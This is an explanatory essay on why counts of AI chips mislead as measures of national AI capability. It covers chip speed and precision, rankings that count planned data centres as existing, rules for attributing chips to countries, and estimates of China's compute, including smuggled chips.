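# Why GPU counts mislead as measures of national AI capability

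## What a GPU count is, and the questions it is used to answer

A GPU count is the number of specialised processors that a country, company or data centre has for artificial intelligence (AI). A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip first designed for drawing images, which AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012. The American company Nvidia is the largest seller. A "GPU count" often also includes chips that other firms design only for AI, such as Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. All of these chips are called accelerators, or AI chips.

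Officials, think tanks and newspapers use GPU counts to compare nations. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a government comparison that gives China "the world's second-largest pool of high-end AI computing capacity". In the same newspaper, Li's *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026) describes a visit to "China's first fully homegrown 100,000-card AI supercluster", where a card is one accelerator on its circuit board. The think-tank chairman Dmitri Alperovitch told a US congressional hearing that "the single most important input to winning is compute", meaning computing power, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

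Alperovitch's claim is at least arguable, and a chip count is a sensible place to begin, but the count misleads when readers take it as a measure of what a country can do with AI. Chips differ greatly in speed, some of the announced ones may not exist or may belong to foreigners, and "what a country can do with AI" covers several things.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, and adds up the products, repeating the multiplication and addition through many layers. An ordinary processor handles a few such operations at a time, while an accelerator does thousands at once, which suits the task because most of the multiplications do not depend on one another.

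A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers that need not be whole. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP measures the size of a job and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works through it, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser and the arithmetic faster. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a survey by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes much of the public data on AI hardware. Models tolerate the coarseness well, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. A speed is therefore ambiguous unless its precision is given. The Chinese government figure behind the second-place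 ranking was 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), and Global Times printed it without a precision. If officials measured at 16 bits, the figure represents about twice as many chips of a given type as it would if they measured at 8.

Chips have also become much faster from one generation to the next. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100, from 2022, cost six times as much as its P100, from 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. One H100 therefore does about a hundred times as much computation as a P100, but each adds one to a GPU count.

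Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it matters most when a trained model is writing an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, it can read them thirty times a second, so a user gets at most about thirty tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Serving many users together lets them share each read, which raises the total output but does not speed up anyone's answer.

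The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the weights over many chips, which pass partial results to one another through links called the interconnect. These links are fast inside a server or a rack (a cabinet of servers) and usually slower between racks. A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one job.

Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes the model. The chips run text through it, compare its guess at each next token with the real one, calculate how to adjust every weight to improve the guess slightly, pool those adjustments across the cluster, and repeat. Inference is running the finished model for users. It depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so rated speed is a poor guide to it. Epoch AI built an index that covers speed, memory and links, and its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity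 for running agents (models that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year in which total 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

### Why computation matters to AI

Models improve fairly predictably as developers put more computation into training them, so developers have used more of it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in that estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would need about 58 days for that run at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below their rated speed.

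Each user's question then takes more computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of inference across all users at many times the cost of training. Before a laboratory commits months of a cluster's time to one design, it also tests many smaller ones, and these experiments compete with training and paying customers for the same chips. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies whose accounts allow a breakdown, according to Epoch AI's analysis.

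Some specialised systems are exceptions. Sastry and colleagues point out that these do impressive work in their own domains with far less computation than the leading general models. A chip count is therefore nearly useless for finding out who has them.

### The case for counting chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI partly through its hardware, and their argument is also the best defence of counting that hardware. They compare compute, data, algorithms and talent as inputs to AI. Only compute rates high on all four properties they consider. Outsiders can detect it, its holder can keep others from using it, anyone with access can measure it, and few firms supply it.

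The supply chain is very narrow. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory they use, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. The chips are also hard to hide in large quantities. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, a current chip draws around 1,000 watts, and useful numbers of them sit in large buildings with conspicuous power lines.

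Chip sales and shipments leave records that can be used to estimate GPU counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes an estimate of world sales, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and press coverage. Customs records show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Similarly, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Trade records can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion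 of exports, and Epoch AI reads the gap as a sign of smuggled chips.

The evidence is thinner for some countries than for others. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries by their clusters and AI-related imports, and labeled the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little.

Analysts count chips first largely because they have no comparable measure of the other inputs. Once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Measures of talent such as citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. This doesn't make methods or people less important. As Sastry and colleagues point out, the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as researchers before them.

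### Three meanings of national AI capability

A government that asks about its AI capability may want to know whether the country can train a leading model, run AI for everyone who wants it, or be cut off by someone abroad.

Training a leading model takes one large cluster for some months, and a country with a modest stock of chips can devote much of it to a single run. This helps explain why Chinese laboratories have kept up as well as they have under American export controls on advanced chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that such controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than any individual training run.

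A rough calculation gives the same impression. If a country's best model reflects its total compute, and the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, then a country with one-seventh of its rival's compute should trail by log 7 / log 5 years, or about 14 months. One-seventh is roughly the ratio of China's share to America's in the customs figures. But the Chinese technology site DoNews, in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026) (roughly, "The computing problem behind the US–China AI contest"), cites research that puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it calls China's strongest model, only about eight months behind the American frontier. According to the same article, Meta alone has more GPU power than all of China's AI companies combined. The GPU count therefore overstated the gap in models. The lag may be shorter because chips were concentrated on a few runs, or because of distillation, which DoNews also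 mentions and which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Running AI at scale is different because each person's question can be processed independently, so chips in separate buildings can all contribute, as can older or slower ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, on a study by Oxford researchers, reports that 33 countries host AI chips in public clouds (computing that anyone can rent) and that nine of them have only the kind suited to inference. The total number of chips matters a good deal for this use, although it has to be compared with demand. Li reports that the 100,000-card hall in Zhengzhou could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. If so, one to two million such cards would meet all of it until demand grew. Beijing may also value this capability most. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the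 United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to general, human-level AI mattered, but describes Chinese policymakers as more concerned with efficient models and wide adoption.

A high GPU count can mislead on the third question, whether somebody abroad could cut the country off. Britain hosts a lot of AI hardware, but according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), it does not control enough of it to depend on in a crisis. Where access runs through foreign companies, those companies or their governments can withdraw it. According to CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, most plans for national self-sufficiency in AI carry this risk. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most countries. Washington has since rescinded the rule, but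 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, took it as a clear signal that the United States is able and willing to control other countries' access.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note that states with AI hardware on their territory are probably better placed to impose their own rules on AI systems. Full independence is much harder. Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions* that even a country that can run all its own AI has to keep importing new chips and models as the old ones go out of date, so some risk always remains. Epoch AI estimates that even China, which designs and makes chips of its own, is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

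### Countries A and B

Suppose country A has announced 300,000 AI chips and country B has announced 100,000. Measured by chip count alone, A is three times as strong as B.

Several corrections stand between that ratio and a statement about capability. Some of the announced chips may be plans, or may sit in warehouses without power, and published rankings have gone wrong in this way. Some of the chips inside A's borders may belong to foreign companies or serve foreign customers, and some of B's companies may rent chips abroad. The chips that remain differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Then there is the question of use. Occupancy is the share of time in which a chip is powered and working on a job, and fraction of peak is the share of its rated speed that it reaches while it works. H100-equivalents multiplied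 by both give delivered compute. Finally, a better method reaches the same level of ability with less computation, which analysts call algorithmic efficiency. Put together:

effective compute = H100-equivalents × occupancy × fraction of peak × algorithmic efficiency

Because the terms multiply, B could narrow the gap without buying more chips. If B's chips were busy twice as much of the time as A's, A's lead would fall from a factor of 3 to 1.5.

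The formula cannot account for two factors. The interconnect limits how much of a country's total computing power can go into one training run, so it matters a lot for training a leading model and much less for serving scattered users. A country also needs people to design the models, keep the clusters running and find customers, and nobody has a good unit for measuring that.

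## Checking that the counted chips exist

National chip totals often include chips that nobody has made yet. Companies announce data centres years ahead, and researchers list them in databases beside machines that already run. Anyone who adds up a column without checking the status of each row counts planned chips as existing ones. Totals also miss existing chips, because many owners never disclose what they have.

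Both faults appear in *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, in which TRG Datacenters, a Texas data-centre company, ranked countries by total computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). The United States came first with 39.7 million and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, followed by Saudi Arabia (7.2 million), South Korea (5.1 million), France (2.4 million) and India (1.2 million). China came seventh with 400,000, less than a fiftieth of the Emirates' figure.

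### Testing the totals

Comparing TRG's ranking with a world total is enough to show that something is wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world total at over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). TRG's figure for the United States alone, published about five months earlier, is roughly two and a half times as large. Epoch also put the power demand of all the world's chips at a little over 10 gigawatts, while TRG credited the United States with 19.8 gigawatts.

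TRG also published chip counts, so a reader can divide each country's H100e by its number of chips. The Emirates' 23.1 million H100e divided by 188,000 chips is about 123 H100e per chip, while the newest Nvidia chips with known numbers in TRG's source data, the GB200 and GB300, are worth about 2.5 each. Saudi Arabia comes out at 133, and South Korea at about 250, using the count of just over 20,000 chips that the data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) printed with the same rankings. France and India both come out at 2.4, which is plausible for modern hardware, but almost none of their chips existed either. Division can therefore reveal implausible figures, but a plausible result doesn't show that the chips exist.

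TRG took its figures from Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers and other large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) introduced that dataset and counted 850,000 H100e running in the United States in March 2025, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The paper estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so true national totals are probably five to ten times higher. That would give the United States between 4 and 9 million and China between 550,000 and 1.1 million. TRG's figure for the United States is more than four times the top of that range, while its figure for China is below the range. The American lead over China is about eightfold in the paper and a hundredfold in TRG's ranking.

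### The planned sites

The gap comes from which rows of the dataset each analysis counted. Epoch AI includes planned clusters on purpose, marks each one "Planned" in a status column, and lets users hide them. Pilz and colleagues removed 113 such rows before they compared countries. They also removed duplicates, doubtful entries and systems too small to qualify, which left 470 of 825 rows, while TRG used 746.

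Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* lists six large sites in the Emirates, all of them planned. They total about 23 million H100e and 6.4 gigawatts, the same as TRG's totals. The second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, accounts for 20 million of those H100e. Nobody had said which chips it would use, so Epoch made what it calls a very rough estimate of its speed from its power supply and completion year, and left the chip count blank. The campus therefore added 20 million to TRG's H100e total and nothing to its chip count, which is why TRG's figures give the Emirates 123 H100e per chip.

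The estimate also assumes much more power-efficient chips than anyone had in 2025. It allows 250 watts per H100e, whereas xAI's Colossus in Memphis needed about 1,400 watts at the time.

The sum is too high even as a forecast for 2030. The plan in Abu Dhabi is to open 200 megawatts first, extend that to 1 gigawatt, and then expand the whole campus to 5 gigawatts. Epoch has a row for each stage, and each later row includes the earlier ones, so adding the three rows counts the first 200 megawatts three times. Pilz and colleagues avoided this by dropping a system once a larger version had replaced it.

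The American total is also mostly planned sites, which account for roughly 38 million of the 39.7 million. About half of the total is a single campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering, which Epoch rated "Unlikely". The Federal Reserve's staff used the same data but counted running and planned sites separately. They found 1,401 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) at 16 bits running in the United States in July 2025, equal to about 1.4 million H100s. Including everything planned through 2030 raised the figure to 40,867 exaFLOP/s, or about 41 million H100s, which is close to the total TRG gave for the present. In the accompanying note, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) warn readers not to treat the planned capacity as a forecast.

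China fell to seventh largely because the data included few of its plans. Voronoi attributed China's low figure to older processors, and China's chips average only about 0.6 H100e each in TRG's figures. But older processors can't explain why South Korea, with 20,000 chips, ranked above China, with 629,000. The large planned Chinese sites in Epoch's public data add up to only about 140,000 H100e, and the Federal Reserve's staff left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they lacked information. TRG was comparing roughly the machines China had in 2025 with those other countries hoped to have by 2030.

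### How the ranking spread

Newspapers and websites, many of them in the Gulf, repeated the list. Gulf Today's *UAE secures second place in global 2025 AI rankings* (2025) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development* both ran it, and Digital Journal reproduced TRG's description almost word for word. Middle East Online's *UAE consolidates position as global AI superpower* said the country "possesses" the 23.1 million. In the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Combs's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reported the ranking and then described the newly unveiled plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, which already accounted for most of the Emirates' score.

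Some versions added errors. MEA Tech Watch's *UAE Ranked World's No. 2 in AI Capability, Surpassing Tech Giants* gave the total as 23.1 "H100-equivalent megabytes" and said the 188,000 chips were H100s and A100s (the H100's slower predecessor). That many H100s and A100s could not total more than 188,000 H100e. The article also said plans were under way to add millions more chips, although the total already included planned chips. In 2026 Voronoi still said that the ten leading countries "operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s.

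TRG named Epoch as its source, which probably helped the figures look sound. On its page for the dataset, *GPU clusters*, Epoch cautions that planned systems may change and that it is less confident in them. Readers who trace a ranking to its source should first look for a status column.

### Announced chips and delivered chips

Going by the completion dates in Epoch's data, little of these totals could have arrived by the end of 2026, even if every project had kept to its schedule. The last column below counts planned sites of at least 10,000 H100e that were due by then and, to be generous, a few with no date.

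| Country | TRG's total (H100e) | Largest site behind it | Due by end of 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW, 2030 | about 340,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | Neom campus, 1.5 GW, 2031 | about 60,000 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | Site in the southwest, 3 GW, 2028 | none |
| France | 2.4 million | Fluidstack campus, 1 GW, 2028 | about 100,000 |
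| India | 1.2 million | Reliance site in Jamnagar, 1 GW, 2027 | about 33,000 |

No country in the table was due to have more than about 4 percent of its total by the end of 2026. South Korea ranks fourth because of one project, which Epoch's source describes with the words "if completed as envisioned by its backers". Germany, tenth on TRG's list with 51,000, looks better because nearly half of its total is in JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich that started up in June 2025 with 23,536 Nvidia chips.

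These dates come from plans as of mid-2025, which builders may change, so the last column is closer to an upper limit than to a count of chips delivered. Inflection AI, an American start-up, said in 2023 that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but Epoch could not tell whether it ever did. Amazon and Nvidia announced a machine with 16,384 chips of one generation and later switched to a newer design. Cloud companies advertise clusters of "up to" some number of chips, which may be what they would build if a customer asked. Epoch marks a 65,536-chip Oracle system as existing but notes that Oracle may only have been advertising its ability to build one.

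An import quota is even weaker evidence. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes an agreement that lets the Emirati company G42 import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The quota doesn't establish how many have been ordered, shipped or plugged in.

The European Union plans five "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, but its call for proposals uses the H100 as the reference. Epoch estimates that about 40,000 newer chips at each site would be enough, so the five sites could have about 200,000 chips in total instead of 500,000. Epoch listed the sites for the second half of 2026, although the EU was still inviting proposals and had not decided where to build them. For several sites in France, the cloud company Sesterce gave chip counts that did not match the power supply, so Epoch used the lower number that the power implied.

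Customs records help show whether hardware is arriving, although they cover servers and parts as well as AI chips. Federal Reserve staff put world imports of such goods at $49.8 billion in July 2025. The United States imported $24.3 billion, China and Hong Kong $9.4 billion, the European Union $4.5 billion and Mexico $3.5 billion. All other countries, including the whole Gulf, South Korea, India and Japan, imported about $8 billion combined. Meta's rumoured campus, which Epoch rates at the same 20 million H100e as the one in Abu Dhabi, was priced at $200 billion. If even half of that went on imported hardware, an equally expensive campus would need about as much as those other countries together import in a year at July's rate.

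A chip that has cleared customs may still be unused because it has no electricity or no customer. Checking whether chips are in use requires different evidence from checking that they exist.

### Machines that never reach the list

A total that excludes planned sites can still be far too low. Pilz and colleagues searched news reports, company announcements and existing lists, and found perhaps 20 to 37 percent of all the H100s Nvidia had made, under 4 percent of Google's TPUs, and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. They found 43 percent of Meta's capacity, 10 percent of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so countries with public supercomputers look somewhat stronger than they are.

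Outsiders can't check Epoch's Chinese entries one by one, since Epoch publishes them without names or links and rounds their figures to one digit. It does this because Chinese websites that foreign researchers cited in the past have disappeared or started serving malware. China's government publishes a much larger national total, but it needs converting before anyone can compare it with figures in H100e.

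Undercounting may distort national shares less than it distorts totals. If a researcher misses about the same fraction of chips in every country, the ratio between two countries will still be roughly right. Pilz and colleagues think their distribution is broadly representative, with about 75 percent of capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch's customs-based estimate uses quite different evidence but gives nearly the same American share and a somewhat smaller Chinese one.

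Still, one large machine can move a country's share by several points when the sample is this small, so the share of a country with only a handful of known clusters is little better than a guess. A Federal Reserve note (2025) used the data through July 2025 and put China's share at 14 percent. The figures its staff published four months later for the same month work out to nearly 18 percent.

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, has almost the reverse of TRG's problem, because it can leave out machines that exist. Since 1993 its editors have ranked machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test known as LINPACK. A planned machine can't get on the list, because the owner has to run the test and send in the result, but taking part is voluntary. A cloud company gains little by taking a huge cluster away from paying work to run LINPACK, and it may not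 want competitors to know the cluster's size. In March 2025 Colossus had more than four times the 16-bit speed of El Capitan, the American government machine that then led the TOP500. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) places El Capitan second in a top ten that does not include Colossus.

Because entering the list is voluntary, a country's standing depends partly on whether its machines' owners submit results. According to Pilz and colleagues, Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions. In June 2026, one owner's submission changed China's standing when LineShine, a Chinese machine that TechSpot (2026) describes as previously unannounced, entered the list in first place.

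LineShine was still first in November 2026, at 2.198 exaFLOP/s, but China ranked only seventh by number of systems, with 18 against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China had 30 systems on the list in June. Only 27 new systems joined the 500-system list in November, so 27 old ones left, at least 12 of them Chinese. The most likely reason is that ageing Chinese entries dropped off the bottom while owners submitted few replacements. The decline does not show that China lost two-fifths of its supercomputers in five months.

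Ranking first among supercomputers is also weak evidence of AI capability. LineShine has no GPUs or other accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, so it would add nothing to a GPU count. LINPACK also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly work at 16 bits or fewer. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, with Japan's Fugaku, which has none. The two systems' LINPACK speeds are fairly close, at 5.6 and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits.

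### Countries A and B after the check

Suppose Country A has announced 300,000 chips, but 100,000 of them are for a campus that is due in 2029 and has a site but no chips yet. Country B's 100,000 are all installed, and a search for unlisted machines finds none in either country. A therefore has 200,000 installed chips to B's 100,000, so it has twice as many as B, not three times as many.

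## Deciding which chips belong to a country

An analyst who knows that a chip exists still has to decide which country to credit with it, and there may be several candidates. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with strong Chinese connections, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Its data centres are in Malaysia. The chips could reasonably be counted as Malaysia's, Singapore's or China's.

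Under a territorial rule, a chip belongs to the country where it sits. Under an ownership rule, it belongs to the country where its owner is headquartered. Under an access rule, it belongs to the country whose firms can use it, whether they bought it, rented it over the internet or had someone smuggle it in.

The three rules would give the same totals if every firm kept its chips at home and used them itself, but much of the AI industry rents its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All except Meta have large businesses renting chips to others. Their share is close to the 72 percent of compute located in the United States, according to Epoch's customs data, but this is a coincidence, because the first figure includes chips these companies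 keep abroad and the second includes chips in America owned by anyone else.

### Which rule fits which question

A laboratory needs a large cluster for some months to train a leading model, and renting one works as well as buying one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The access rule is therefore the right one for measuring the ability to train leading models, since an ownership count would credit two of the strongest laboratories in the world with almost no chips.

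Counting the chips a country can access is also a good way to judge whether it can run AI for everyone there who wants it, provided the analyst subtracts domestic chips that serve foreigners. But China restricts firms from sending their users' data abroad, so a Chinese company with chips in Malaysia can use them for customers in Jakarta more easily than for a hospital in Chengdu. When data has to stay in the country, counting the chips located there is a better guide.

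A government that wants to know whether it could be cut off from computing power should count only chips that are on its soil and owned by its own firms. A foreign host can close a data centre, and a foreign owner can withdraw service from one inside the country, which is roughly Britain's problem. By this test, a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen is safer for China than a rented one in Malaysia. But Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, treats how well other engineers can repair them as an open question.

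None of the three rules depends on whose models the chips run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American leadership in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a way to spread. An American cloud company that runs a Chinese model for a customer in Texas adds nothing to China's compute under any of the rules, but it increases the use of Chinese AI. A government that cares mainly about influence would want figures on model use as well as chips.

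### China's share under each rule

Chinese firms owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centres. It puts every Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chip bought by a mainland customer into one Chinese category. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and chips from China's smaller manufacturers.

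A country's share depends on uncertain estimates of what everyone else owns. Epoch's estimate for Google's own TPU chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents, a gap larger than its estimate for all Chinese owners combined.

Epoch's customs-based estimate for the period since 2022 counts chips by territory and gives China about 10 percent of the world's AI compute. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins them to their memory, so Epoch can trace them from there through trade records. It then adds the chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) reported that China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. The same report gives the United States 78 percent of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, so the gap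 was still widening.

The main weakness of using customs records is that analysts have to infer how much compute each shipment held. Smuggling affects import records less than one might expect. Smugglers have to deceive officials in the exporting country, but selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so they have less reason to hide the chips on arrival. That would explain why China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded exporting to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses this gap as evidence of smuggling.

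ChinaTalk counted chips by access, including smuggled and rented ones, and estimated 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24 percent.

These three figures conflict less than they seem to. ChinaTalk built its total from four sources, so a reader can apply the other rules by leaving out some of those sources.

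| Source of China's compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Legal imports and Huawei's chips, roughly what Epoch's ownership data cover, come to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world total. Adding smuggled chips and those of the smaller Chinese makers brings the total on Chinese soil to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent. Including remote access raises the share to 14 percent. The ownership estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch. The agreement on territory is better evidence, since customs records are a largely separate source.

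The American lead also depends on the rule. It is about 7 to 1 by territory. By ownership it is at least 13 to 1, counting only the five hyperscalers on the American side. By access it is at most about 6 to 1, even if Americans could use every chip that the Chinese don't. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has "roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China", which fits the territorial rule, though Wang doesn't name one.

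Counting the chips firms can use instead of the chips they own can reverse a comparison, such as the one DoNews made between Meta and all of China's AI companies. Epoch estimates that Meta has about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, which is twice what Chinese firms own but less than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates they can use.

Hong Kong is hard to classify in a territorial count. Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage there, waiting to go to the mainland, according to Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile equals a third of the total that ChinaTalk places on Chinese soil. Analysts who group Hong Kong with the mainland, as the Federal Reserve's staff did in their import figures, would include the stockpile, while those who count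 only the mainland would not. Under the access rule, the chips don't count toward any country's total until someone installs them.

### Legal imports and Chinese chips

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Chinese buyers got about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before Washington restricted exports of that chip in October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, until new export rules stopped those sales a year later. Next came the H20, which has much less arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. Chinese firms had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, which ChinaTalk converts to only about 224,000 H100 equivalents. It notes that an H20 may be better than an H100 at answering users, so this conversion may undervalue the H20 for that work.

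Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute in chips made by Chinese firms, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip division comes next with about 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only about 70,000 H100 equivalents. The unit counts come from company reports and should improve, since several of these firms plan to go public. ChinaTalk is less sure that the chips reach their advertised speeds.

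The four low ends in the table add up to 1.75 million H100e and the four high ends to 4.8 million, which is almost exactly ChinaTalk's range for the total. All four estimates are unlikely to be too high at once, or all too low, so if their errors were independent, the 90 percent range for the total would be narrower than the one printed. The errors probably aren't fully independent, though, since a ban on one kind of chip pushes buyers towards both smuggling and renting.

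A second estimate, by ChinaTalk writer Nick Corvino, supports the middle of the range. He estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare notes until both had finished. ChinaTalk still claims to be right only within an order of magnitude, so the matching medians do not make the estimate precise.

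The Chinese government's total for the end of 2025 can serve as the other check, at least for chips on Chinese soil. If the total is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If it is an 8-bit figure, it equals only 800,000, which would mean that either the officials missed a lot of chips or ChinaTalk counted too many.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute physically in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more compute than legal imports and Chinese-made chips combined.

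Epoch estimated this figure in two ways, by counting chips that leave the legitimate supply chain and by counting chips that reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two counts should give about the same total.

To count chips leaving a country, Epoch added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of them arrived. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none are.

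Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, a rate based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This guess affects the estimate more than any other. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent.

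To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch's estimates range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch also assumes that roughly a fifth of smuggled chips reach their users without going through a dealer.

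The dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, and the allegations give 530,000. Epoch combined the two, giving more weight to the allegations because court documents include specific quantities.

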